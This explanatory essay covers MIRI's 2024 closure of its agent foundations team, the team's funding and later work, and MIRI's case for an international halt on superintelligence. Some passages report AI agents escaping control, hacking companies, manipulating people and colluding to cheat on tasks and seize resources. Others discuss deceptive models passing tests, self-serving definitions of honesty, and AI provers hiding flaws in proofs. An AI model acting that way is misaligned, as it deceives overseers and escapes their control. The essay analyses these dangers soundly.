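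In its June newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would continue their work as independent researchers. MIRI explained that as AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time. It praised the team for making a true attempt at one of the most important problems humanity faces.

The same newsletter reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which it had started the year before to solve the alignment problem within four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had complained that it struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. MIRI called this extremely concerning as a sign of how seriously OpenAI took safety. The people involved gave different reasons for the two closures. Leike still believed in his team's work and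 thought OpenAI had given it too few resources, whereas MIRI's leaders no longer expected their own team's work to succeed in time.

MIRI described the team's departure as "parting ways", but Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of work for just over a month. "Eliminated" is more accurate, because the leadership made the decision and the researchers lost their salaries. The newsletter's phrase "independent researchers" was also optimistic in his case, since he had not yet found any funding. Still, the two sides disagreed less than "eliminated" suggests. Several people at MIRI had told Demski that he should continue roughly the same research, so they evidently thought it was worth his time even though MIRI would no longer pay for it.

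### The options MIRI considered

MIRI's senior leadership considered keeping the team by either giving it a different focus or making it an independent group with restricted funding under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, as MIRI had done for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In its newsletter, MIRI mentioned both options and said that parting ways "made the most sense", but did not explain what was wrong with the alternatives. Any explanation has to rely on other people's comments and what is known of MIRI's situation.

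Giving the team a new focus would have let MIRI keep people who knew its thinking well and had worked together for years. Thiergart's footnote included a version of this idea, and the new governance team needed researchers. But the agent foundations researchers were skilled in logic and probability theory, while much of technical governance is about computer chips, testing and law, and MIRI could hire specialists in those areas. The researchers also had reasons to stay with their subject, and people inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski not to switch.

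Fiscal sponsorship is harder to dismiss. Donors give money to an established charity for a particular group, and the charity does the administration while the group runs itself and chooses its own research. The group can spend only what donors have given for it, so MIRI would not have had to pay for research it had lost hope in. Sponsorship by MIRI would also have made American donors' gifts to the whole team tax-deductible from the start. After Demski opened an account on Patreon, a website for small regular payments, a reader advised him to apply to the funding site Manifund as well so that American donors could get this deduction.

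One commenter on the June announcement was surprised that MIRI had turned the option down. The commenter argued that the point of halting AI development is to use the extra time for something, and that MIRI itself thinks somebody has to solve these problems eventually. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though the employee personally thought it was good that the research existed. That explains why MIRI stopped paying the researchers, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to administer other people's donations to them.

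MIRI may have had other reasons. A sponsor is legally responsible for how a group uses its money, and the sponsor's staff spend time on the group's payroll and accounts. The researchers would also have remained associated with MIRI just as it began to campaign for a halt. Another commenter thought that both sides would gain from a clean break, because MIRI could take more risks in its advocacy and the researchers could approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

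At least one critic thought the closure a very bad move and drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the research might prove crucial and that people should have it ready in case AI systems became able to help with it. After talking with the team, the critic decided not to publish the letter and came to think that an organisation devoted to agent foundations would be healthier, because it could raise its own money and set its own agenda, and its researchers would no longer work for leaders who had little hope in their work. The critic then spent several weeks helping the researchers look for a fiscal sponsor and advising them on how to form an organisation. Sponsorship looked likely to work out for most of them individually, but the team had not agreed on a leadership structure or a common agenda. A second supporter saw no need for a common agenda and preferred an umbrella organisation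 that would host people with separate projects.

The case for independence is good, but it depends on the researchers having an organisation to go to, and at the end of June they had none. MIRI could have afforded a slower handover. Its *Financial Statements* (2025) show net assets of $15.2 million at the end of 2024. But it was living on savings. It took in only about $600,000 in donations and grants that year and spent $6.5 million, so every additional salary would have left it less time to pursue its new strategy.

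### Grants to outside researchers

MIRI had also supported researchers outside its staff. Its audited accounts and its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), the annual filing that American charities must make public, give the totals for the years before and after the decision.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on research | $5,098,504 | $3,249,353 |
| Spending on outreach | $948,460 | $1,758,514 |
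| Grants to others, audited accounts | $318,000 | $119,058 |
| Grants to others, tax return | $318,000 | $280,536 |
| Grants promised but unpaid at the end of the year | $75,000 | $0 |

Research spending fell by 36% and outreach spending rose by 85%. These figures understate the change, because the 2024 research total includes half a year of the agent foundations team's salaries, and MIRI counts most of its new governance work as research. Much of the reduction in alignment research had come earlier. MIRI (2025) wrote that its staff was largest in 2020, when it spent $7.7 million, and that spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022 after it scaled back.

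MIRI's grant spending fell by 63% in 2024 according to its audited accounts, but by only 12% according to its tax return. The most likely explanation is that the accountants labelled the same payments differently. Both documents give the same total for research, to within a dollar, and the audited accounts count all grants as research. The $161,000 missing from the accounts' grant figure is therefore probably elsewhere in their research spending, for instance among payments to contractors. If so, MIRI may have paid outside researchers almost as much in 2024 as in 2023.

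Neither set of figures shows that the grants stopped in 2024. MIRI owed $75,000 in promised grants at the end of 2023 and nothing a year later. That is consistent with winding the grants down, but MIRI would also have owed nothing if it had paid everything by then and planned to make new grants in 2025.

The best-documented recipient is Vanessa Kosoy, who lives in Israel and worked on infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel. The theory is part of what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to use the mathematics of machine learning to describe agents and prove that they will behave safely. In her LessWrong profile, Kosoy said she was supported by MIRI and by the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes many small grants for work on risks to humanity's future. She was a MIRI research associate, which she said meant that MIRI gave her money but she was not an employee and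 did not know its secrets. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* also introduced her as an independent researcher supported by MIRI.

The fund's own report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists a grant of $100,000 to cover half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, with MIRI paying the other half. The fund had made a similar grant in late 2020. Her stipend was therefore about $100,000 a year, and MIRI's share about $50,000. If MIRI recorded its share as a grant, it was roughly a sixth of the grants MIRI reported for 2023.

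The report covers grants that the fund made between January 2022 and April 2023, so a two-year stipend would probably have run out between early 2024 and spring 2025. MIRI's half may have ended then too, which would fit the drop in its grants. In that case, the arrangement ended as planned, and MIRI did not withdraw Kosoy's funding early. It is unclear whether this is what happened, or exactly when her support from MIRI stopped.

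The reasons for the fund's grant also help explain why researchers like Kosoy depend on so few funders. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the application, had engaged relatively little with the central agenda. He found the work very dense and had not met anyone who could explain it to him simply. He relied on good references, and on comments by Kosoy in other discussions that he thought showed a deep understanding of alignment. He guessed that the research would expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, but warned that he did not much trust his own predictions about it. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had similar difficulty judging MIRI's work in 2016. Funders who cannot judge such research directly have to trust someone who can, and for a long time MIRI was the obvious choice.

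### The alignment research MIRI still supports

Some people outside MIRI believed it had given up technical work altogether. One forum user wrote that MIRI had ended all its funding of safety research despite having plenty of money, and argued that its leaders' experience should also count against other neglected approaches. Another user agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky about the research MIRI had been funding but saw no reason to extend their verdict to other theories, such as natural abstractions and singular learning theory.

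MIRI still funded some alignment research after the closure, so the claim that all funding had ended is false. In June 2024, in the discussion of the closure, a MIRI employee wrote that MIRI was still sponsoring some alignment research and would probably sponsor more directions later. Another employee, on the communications team, described MIRI's research that year as the new governance team plus some alignment research, though much less than before. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that it continued to support some alignment research, and a year later it mentioned "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

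However, little alignment research remains at MIRI, which has given few details about it. The sentence from December 2025 comes at the end of a long description of MIRI's communications and governance work, as an example of other things its staff do, and doesn't name the researchers or their subject. The term "in-house" also leaves it unclear whether MIRI still funds anyone outside. MIRI projected spending about $8 million in 2026, including $2.3 million on research. Most of the governance team's costs come out of that $2.3 million, so the alignment research budget must be considerably smaller.

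In its 2024 tax return, MIRI described its research programme as technical work in the service of AI governance. The three publications it named were about testing AI systems and verifying international agreements. In its audited accounts for the same year, MIRI still said it pursues its aims by studying "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior". This is probably standard wording that nobody had updated, and the tax return is the better guide to what the staff were doing.

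The tax return also lists Garrabrant, Demski and Fallenstein among the people MIRI paid in 2024. The list covers the whole calendar year, including the six months before the team left, so being on it doesn't mean they stayed.

### What the researchers did next

Demski went on with agent foundations research after leaving MIRI, but a month later his funding was precarious. He was seeking support on Patreon, which he would have liked to become his main source of income, though he didn't expect it to. He preferred getting money directly from many people who thought his work important to regularly justifying it in grant applications. One reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest level to make up a salary. Others urged him to offer much higher levels, and somebody soon signed up for $500.

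Demski also used his freedom to work in the open. Highly secret work had left him feeling somewhat burned out, whereas Soares had defended MIRI's secrecy partly because researchers said it helped them think freely. Demski also found it hard to see how such work could do any good. People at MIRI had assumed that something would happen if they discovered something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He thought secrecy slowed the research considerably because nobody outside could respond to it, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He still accepted secrecy for some work, mainly work that could make AI dangerously more capable.

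Demski planned to write more for the public and to let anyone listen to some of his research calls. He continued to produce theorems after MIRI stopped paying him. He later advertised for collaborators on his research into tiling, and in 2025 he published *Understanding Trust* with two co-authors.

The researchers were looking for money at a difficult time. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the few places where an individual could apply, had already run short in 2023. Bergal and colleagues reported that applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve and was spending about that much every month. It had raised its standards at the end of 2022, and calculated that it would have rejected 28% of the grants it made earlier that year under the new standards. These figures are a year older than the closure,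 so they show only roughly what the team faced. The fund also got about 45% of its money in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, whose reviewers had been unimpressed by MIRI's research, so researchers who left MIRI had few independent sources to try.

Several former members of the team tried to raise money together through the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE). A person involved in the network said it applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on their behalf but received relatively little. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* lists a grant of $79,000 to the network in 2025. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Another charity, Ashgro, received it for the network, which was part of what MIRI had considered doing for the team.

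AFFINE's grant was less than one year of Kosoy's stipend, so it could not have supported several researchers for long. In the same year the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered MIRI $1.6 million, about twenty times as much, on condition that other donors matched it. MIRI was a much larger organisation with a long record and AFFINE was new, so the two amounts are not fully comparable. Still, the hope that the researchers would find it easier to raise money without MIRI had not come true by then. The person involved in AFFINE wrote that the field still had no institutional home and that individuals would probably have to keep applying separately.

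AFFINE is also the name of a month-long seminar on AI alignment, created by Mateusz Bagiński. It is unclear how closely the seminar and the network are connected. In a funding request on Manifund, the seminar's organisers reported that thirty people had attended the first one, in the Czech Republic, with Demski among the mentors. They had planned talks and workshops four days a week and left two days for sessions that participants arranged themselves. A second seminar was due the following January. The organisers hoped to add a longer fellowship and eventually a centre to help start new research organisations. Their immediate request was smaller and included two months' pay for themselves at the minimum wage.

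The AFFINE organisers want to give people time to be confused about alignment and to question its basic assumptions. MIRI in 2014 looked for problems that mathematicians could start on at once, but the organisers believe that such clearly defined problems will not fill the gaps in people's understanding of alignment, and that funding and career incentives favour them too much. They described the response from participants and visiting mentors as overwhelmingly positive, but this doesn't show that the seminar will lead to research, and it is too early to tell whether it will add to the small number of people who do this work.

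Governments have become another possible source of support for related theory. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which publishes lists of problems for researchers to work on. One open question in AISI's *Learning Theory* draws directly on Kosoy's papers. Many theoretical results about ideal agents assume a reasoner like AIXI, which weighs more hypotheses than any real machine could handle. AISI asks for a more limited way of expressing hypotheses that still favours simple ones but lets a computer find the best plan in a reasonable time. The computer should also be able to work out how much an agent loses by having to learn about its world instead of knowing it from the start. Proofs about alignment might then apply to systems that people can build.

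By listing the question, AISI invited new work on one of Kosoy's problems, which a researcher could take up without MIRI. But the list doesn't show that Kosoy or anyone else from MIRI's former team received money from the project. Most of it concerns how current neural networks learn, and researchers trained in agent foundations would be competing with many machine learning specialists.

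## The argument that the research would take too long

MIRI's leaders closed the agent foundations team because they no longer expected its work to produce significant results in time. They think much the same of alignment research in general, and this is the first step in their case for a halt, an international agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence with no fixed end date. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

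1. Superintelligence may arrive within years.
2. Aligning it is very hard and could take much longer than that.
3. Researchers, including MIRI's own, have made little of the progress they need.
4. Alignment research is therefore unlikely to matter unless somebody first buys it more time.

The conclusion does not rule out research. In its strategy update of January 2024, MIRI wrote that it had become more pessimistic about technical work succeeding "if policy interventions fail to buy the research field more time". MIRI thought that political efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. Someone certain that governments would never agree to a halt could therefore accept all three premises and still put their effort into research.

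### Why MIRI expects alignment to take so long

Developers usually get AI systems to work by correcting them after they fail. MIRI's *The Problem*, its public statement of the case, argues that this method won't work for a system that could kill everyone, because its makers may not survive the first serious mistake. They would have to solve many problems at the first attempt, including some that don't appear in the weaker systems they could practise on. MIRI argues that tests don't solve this, and compares them to judging whether somebody would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Training on human ratings works only as long as the raters can follow what the system proposes.

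MIRI says it could "easily see it taking multiple generations of researchers" to align superintelligence. It doubts that a well-funded crash programme would shorten this much. Whoever ran the programme would have to pick out the few people who can tell a sound plan from a lethal one, among many with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. Its leaders would also have to be willing to reject every early proposal if all of them were bad. MIRI thinks too few people can judge plans this well to staff the programme.

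MIRI wrote in 2024 that humanity's understanding of alignment was vastly lower than the task was likely to require. It thought most of the field was working on topics unrelated to the main difficulties, or was assuming those difficulties away. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper on logical induction, wrote in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades still wouldn't come close to solving the problem. He called this estimate very rough.

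All of these are judgements, because nobody has a way to measure how much of the problem remains. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, thought in 2011 that MIRI was overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly. After the strategy update, he thought it was probably overconfident in the opposite direction. He doubted that anyone could be so sure, this far ahead, how hard alignment is.

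Another commenter on the strategy update thought that people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter counted only ten to twenty people who had ever tried an original approach, many of whom shared the same background assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, and then Einstein published special relativity. Progress in such a field can look impossible until someone finds the right concepts. The commenter wanted more people working from different assumptions and worried that the move towards policy would leave fewer.

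This is a good reason not to treat twenty slow years as proof that the next twenty will be slow. It is a weaker reason to expect a breakthrough, because histories of science mostly cover questions that somebody answered. MIRI can also accept most of this argument. If a breakthrough might come next year or in sixty years, a plan that needs one soon is a gamble, and a halt improves the odds that it comes in time.

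Dai estimated about a 50% chance of doom from a failure of alignment and about a 50% chance of doom even if alignment succeeds, counting the loss of most of the future's value as doom. This leaves about a 25% chance of a good outcome. Dai considered these odds more than enough to justify something like a pause, so the case for slowing down doesn't depend on MIRI's certainty that alignment is out of reach. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) agrees with much of MIRI's account of the danger but somewhat disagrees with its advice to halt for a long time.

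### How much time MIRI thought there was

In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do what people can do across most subjects. The poll used the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. The majority expected AGI in under 10 years, while one researcher answered 52.

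The median is the better summary, because a single answer of 52 years pulls up the mean. MIRI didn't say how many people took part, but if there were ten, leaving out the highest answer would lower the mean from 14.6 years to about 10.4. The poll covered only MIRI staff, some of whom may have joined because they already expected AGI soon. It is still the best record of how much time the staff thought they had when MIRI changed its strategy.

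People close to the subject now expect to have less time. Soares estimated in October 2026 that AI could cause human extinction within a decade, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026). In November, Zvi wrote in the newsletter issue *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though they might not.

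### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows how the premises fit together. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that the chance that AGI has not yet arrived halves every 9 years, which matches the median in MIRI's poll. If research needs *t* more years, and AI development continues throughout, the chance that the research finishes first is

2^(−*t*/9)

Research that needs 20 years has about a 21% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. If a 15-year halt began today and the researchers kept working through it, AGI could arrive first only during the last 5 years of their work, and their chance of finishing in time would rise to about 68%.

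The gain depends on someone doing the research during the halt. If research proceeds at half speed, researchers complete 7.5 years' worth and have 12.5 years left when the halt ends. If everyone stops, all 20 years of work remain, and the halt has only postponed the problem.

| 20 years of research needed | Years exposed to the risk | Chance of finishing before AGI |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 20 | 21% |
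| 15-year halt, research continues | 5 | 68% |
| 15-year halt, research at half speed | 12.5 | 38% |
| 15-year halt, no research | 20 | 21% |

The same premises therefore support both a halt and keeping the research going. They may also explain why MIRI doesn't want to fix an end date in advance, since a halt has to last nearly as long as the research takes to be of much use. If alignment takes two generations, say 60 years, the chance of finishing in time is about 1% without a halt and 3% with a 15-year halt.

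The calculation generously assumes that everyone obeys the halt and that AI development resumes afterwards where it left off. If computer chips kept improving in the meantime, or some developers worked in secret, AGI might follow soon after the halt ended. The calculation also assumes that the research will succeed if it has enough time, an assumption MIRI's leaders had given up for agent foundations.

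### Who would do the research during a halt

The commenter who questioned the closure in June 2024 pointed out that a halt is useful only if somebody uses the extra time. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee and the main writer of *The Problem*, replied that the leadership lacked hope in agent foundations in particular. He added that MIRI was open to promising projects that suited it, whether they would be valuable without a pause or only with one.

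Bensinger's answer means that the time argument alone can't justify the closure. If agent foundations was sound but slow, a halt would give it the time it needed, so MIRI had a reason to keep it going. To justify closing the team, MIRI also had to believe that the work would probably fail, or matter little, even with many more years. Soares and Yudkowsky held a view of this kind: they thought humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its current level of ability and should leave the problem to people with enhanced intelligence. The commenter had anticipated this reply and pointed out that those people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

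Another participant in the same discussion argued that the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of new insights about alignment, so a year's delay is worth little if nobody does useful research in that year. Concentrating entirely on a pause would make sense only if the pause were nearly complete and indefinite. MIRI is asking for such a pause, but a shorter or less complete one is easier to imagine, and the amount of research already under way would then matter a great deal.

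A person who worked at MIRI until early 2026 gave an account of its position that fits this reasoning. The former employee wrote that campaigning and technical research were both necessary, because nobody at MIRI wanted to halt AI forever and the world would eventually need a technical solution. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) also treats the two as separate requirements. It distinguishes safety progress, the ability to develop more capable AI safely, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

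There is still a choice about where the next dollar or recruit should go. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated this, persuaded each other on many points and ended up much closer to agreement. MIRI's choice was easier to defend than the same choice by the whole field would be, since other organisations were funding alignment research and few were campaigning for a halt. But hardly anyone else was funding agent foundations. A researcher such as Kosoy cost about $100,000 a year, so funding a few of them would have been cheap insurance in case the leadership was wrong.

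MIRI's pessimism may also have affected people it never employed. One commenter on the strategy update thought MIRI's "giving up" had done more harm than good by demoralising motivated young people who might have worked on the problem. Another, on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. Someone replied to the first commenter that people should do what they think will work, and shouldn't keep up a plan they have lost faith in just so that others will try it. The replier had also found MIRI's change of course demoralising, but intended to carry on regardless.

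That reply is right about honesty, but it doesn't settle how large the harm was, and nobody has counted the people who gave up. MIRI's view has spread. In the 2026 discussion among mathematicians, one participant argued that the present researchers seemed incapable of making progress and that newcomers should work on stopping AI instead. Others have kept starting new projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute had joined others from Timaeus, a startup working on alignment theory, to form a nonprofit called Sequent. Their reason was that "alignment is not on track". They share MIRI's third premise, but they responded by trying a range of neglected research directions.

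### How alignment has gone since

The third premise is also the one that events could most easily overturn. Dai warned MIRI about this in the discussion of the strategy update. If MIRI relied entirely on the message that alignment is hard, and the next few years brought progress, or something most people couldn't tell from progress, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A MIRI staff member agreed that if MIRI turned out to be wrong about alignment, people should trust it less on other subjects. The staff member wasn't nervous about relying on the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, but would be much less keen on government intervention without it.

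Some researchers believe this progress has come. Davidad, of the British research funder ARIA, has lowered his probability of doom from 70% in 2022 to under 5%, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, a summary of a podcast interview. He thinks ordinary training methods have worked better than expected, including constitutional training, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. In his view, models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 showed signs of real wisdom and weren't just good at pretending to have it.

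This change of mind rests on one person's reading of how models behave, and MIRI argues that behaviour can't settle the question. A model can give the right answers in an ethics test without having the values those answers express. MIRI compares such a model to a tiger trained not to eat its keeper. The tiger has learned to connect certain acts with certain results, and it may act differently if it gets hungry enough.

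The summer of 2026 brought evidence on the other side. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which looks back on the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book of the same name, reports that AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By July, agents were hacking other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic they manipulated people. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August it emerged that the events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Groups of agents had worked together to cheat on their tasks and to get resources and internet access.

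These writers have an obvious interest in alarming incidents, and the agents were still weak enough for people to shut down. There is also some tension in MIRI counting bad behaviour by today's models as a warning about superintelligence when it holds that good behaviour is no guide. But the two aren't equivalent evidence, because companies have strong commercial reasons to make their current agents obey and can test and correct them repeatedly. If they fail under those conditions, that is a reason to doubt that they could succeed at the first attempt with something far more capable. If they succeed, it remains uncertain whether they could do the same with the more capable system.

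Specialists who disagree with MIRI about much else have also not concluded that the problem is nearly solved. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who believes AI can be built safely. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. He doesn't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans to use AI to speed up the research.

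Those plans are the main alternative to MIRI's fourth step, because they would replace many years of human work with a short period of work by very capable AI. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a global pause lasting decades, but describes a fallback in case there isn't one. The leading companies that care about alignment would stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead over their rivals to do research with the help of the most advanced AI available. The lead might be two months or six. Alexander calls this plan dangerous, and defends it only because he can't think of a better one for a world without a pause.

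In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that the plan amounts to racing in practice, since a company must build dangerous AI quickly to have a lead it can use. MIRI objects that people would be relying on AI they haven't yet aligned to help them work out how to align its successors. How serious this is depends on whether people can check that help, which is easiest in mathematics.

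### Whether AI mathematicians change the estimate

When MIRI closed the agent foundations team, its leaders were estimating how long human mathematicians would need for the research. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics. Buterin said that AI had gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 2026. Clark reported in *Import AI 480* that Physical Superintelligence, an AI science startup, had proved a quantum conjecture. He wrote that it is rapidly becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge.

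Around the end of 2024, an undergraduate had urged alignment researchers to prepare for this in *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, which disputes the common belief that theoretical work matters only if AGI is far away. A computer can check a formal proof conclusively, which makes proofs ideal for training AI, so the student expected AI to improve at them faster than at almost anything else. For a while, researchers would have the equivalent of a brilliant doctoral student available at any moment, while AI was still poor at long-term planning. The scarce skill would then be asking good questions. The student advised every researcher to list 100 to 1,000 of them, and to accept only proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, because AI models tended to obscure the flaws in proofs they couldn't complete.

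The student expected all this within two or three months. That was too soon, but the prediction about proofs has come true. The critic who drafted an open letter against the closure had wanted the research to be ready for this kind of help.

Another argument is that better proofs help safety more than they help AI development. Companies can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping whatever works, and theory has contributed little to their progress. A safety method has to work every time, including the first, and a proof can offer that. A 2026 forum post used this argument to call for large investments in AI-assisted alignment theory. Its author knew of almost nobody who was building the means to turn $100 million of computing into mathematics that matters for safety.

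The usual reply is that proofs were never the main obstacle. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem of his that he knew to be true as soon as he thought of it. Stating it exactly and proving it were straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to express. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, July 2026), co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao, contrasted AI's success on well-defined problems with what it called fundamental limits in frontier research. The proofs of that autumn have made this judgement out of date for frontier problems that have an exact statement. The Riemann hypothesis has had one since 1859, but nobody has written down exactly what it would mean for a neural network to have the aims its makers intended.

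MIRI's own results fit this pattern. The main step in logical induction was finding the right criterion, from which most of the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues wanted followed. Functional decision theory still lacks a definition, because nobody can say what would be different if a mathematical function had an output that it can't have. One participant in the 2026 discussion used this as an example of an ill-defined problem. Somebody first has to decide, by philosophical argument, what properties such an impossible situation should have. The same participant warned that exact questions about what computer programs will do are often intractable, and that agent foundations has relied on them since the beginning.

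*Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the field, gives a related reason why a theorem-prover can't simply take over the work. A mathematical theorem is valid if it follows from the axioms, whether or not they describe anything real, while a scientific theory has to fit observations and predict new ones. The researcher's work doesn't quite fit either description. Its concepts have to capture something true about agents, including agents that don't exist yet, so neither a proof nor an experiment can fully confirm them.

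The results would also be hard to trust, because Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its definitions but not that the definitions describe the system somebody is going to switch on. The evolved oscillator, for example, picked up signals from nearby computers. Engineers might have proved, from a complete description of the parts on the board, that the circuit could not produce its signal. Lean would have accepted the proof, but the proof would have been wrong about the real circuit because the description left out radio waves. The problem is worse if an AI also supplies the definitions. A deceptive AI could propose a definition of honesty that its own behaviour satisfied, and every theorem proved from that definition would still be correct.

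AI provers could still help people find definitions. The forum writer agreed that alignment needs better concepts more than it needs guarantees, but argued that people find concepts faster when they can test them easily. If a prover had existed in 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues could have tried many candidate criteria and quickly learned which implied the properties they wanted. Another forum writer suggested a way to tell whether AI had gone further than this, saying they would be really surprised by a system that reinvented most of the definitions mathematicians use, rather than one that proved things with definitions people had supplied.

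The undergraduate's project shows on a small scale how much work must come before a prover can help. The student spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that its users had not yet defined most of the concepts in the questions, including computational complexity and Nash equilibria, the standard concept of a stable outcome in game theory. The student could not write the questions in Lean without these definitions and began adding them, but the work grew too large for one person and the winter holiday ended.

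More people are now attempting this research. A mathematician in the 2026 discussion announced Math for AI Safety, a public collection of problems that began as a survey paper. While the paper was being written, Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research areas. Other participants recommended Kosoy's agenda and a new organisation called Resolution. Benson-Tilsen doubted that such efforts would reach the parts of the problem that matter, because in his experience pointing people at them doesn't work. He wrote that few people are willing to live with an unresolved question for years and keep revising their basic ideas, though he acknowledged that he might be deluded.

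The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to help. In it, the chance of finishing in time depends only on the ratio of the research's length to the time it takes the chance of no AGI to halve. If AI cuts the research from 20 years to 10 and nothing else changes, the chance of finishing in time rises from 21% to 46%. But the progress that produced these provers has also brought AGI closer. If the chance of no AGI now halves every 3 years instead of every 9, 10 years of research have only a 10% chance of finishing first. The research would have to take less than 7 years to get the chance back to 21%.

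AI-assisted mathematics therefore weakens MIRI's time argument only if it speeds up alignment research more than AI in general speeds up the arrival of AGI. According to the forum post, AI's mathematical ability was improving considerably faster than its ability to do AI research, which would give theory time to catch up. That is plausible for questions whose terms are already defined. For instance, Demski and his co-authors could prove one of their theorems about trust between agents only by assuming that each self-modification changes a single response. Looking for a proof without this assumption is a precisely defined task that someone could give to an AI system today at little cost. For the parts of agent foundations that still lack definitions, the autumn's proofs are much weaker evidence that MIRI's estimate was too long.

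## The argument that governments could agree to halt AI development

If alignment needs more time than AI companies will allow, someone has to hold them back, and MIRI wants governments to do this together. In the January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon defined the goal as an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands such systems far better, with good grounds for its confidence, and can keep them away from malicious or careless people. The halt would have no set end date and would cover every country that could build such a system.

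Several weaker proposals sound similar:

- A pause has an end date. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for six months without training any AI system stronger than GPT-4. Companies could then carry on, even if nobody understood the systems any better.
- Licensing and testing rules let companies continue if they meet certain conditions. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires evaluation and reporting for general-purpose systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.
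- Company pledges work only as long as companies keep them. In September 2026 leading technology firms agreed to police themselves after a meeting at the White House, in an accord that was only "morally binding", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).
- An off switch is MIRI's fallback if governments won't agree to a halt. They would create the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field, and decide later whether to use them.

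Some proposals combine licensing with a partial halt. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, demanded licensing and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself. The halt would close one route to superintelligence but leave others open.

Yudkowsky set out the strictest version in TIME magazine in 2023, in reply to the open letter. He argued that a six-month pause was not enough, and that to prevent catastrophe governments would at least have to ban new large training runs worldwide and indefinitely. An international agreement "with actual teeth" would enforce the ban.

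### When a halt would end

MIRI has written that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. But the conditions for ending a halt would be hard to apply. Regulators would have to decide when people understood AI well enough, and companies would press them to end the halt. MIRI acknowledges that regulators may have trouble telling when it is safe to resume development.

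To get round this, Soares proposed that researchers stop trying to build general AI from scratch and instead try to make people more intelligent, either biologically or by "uploading", which means running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. He thought this carried far lower risks and that a regulator could recognise success much more easily. Soares and Yudkowsky hope that the enhanced people would then solve alignment. Others at MIRI differ in how hopeful they are about this.

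One objection is that enhancing human intelligence would take too long. A commenter on the strategy update thought mind uploading was many decades away, because no brain imaging method comes close to the detail it needs. Selecting embryos for intelligence over several generations might produce much smarter people within a century or two. If enhancement takes 60 years, the halt would have to last through about 15 American presidential elections.

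Another commenter argued that this was a reason to start now, so that a community of researchers would be ready to use even a short or fragile halt. A third doubted that uploading was safe, since even a kind person with superhuman abilities might destroy everyone else by accident. The reply was that researchers could upload many people with different values and enhance them slowly, so that nobody got far ahead of the rest.

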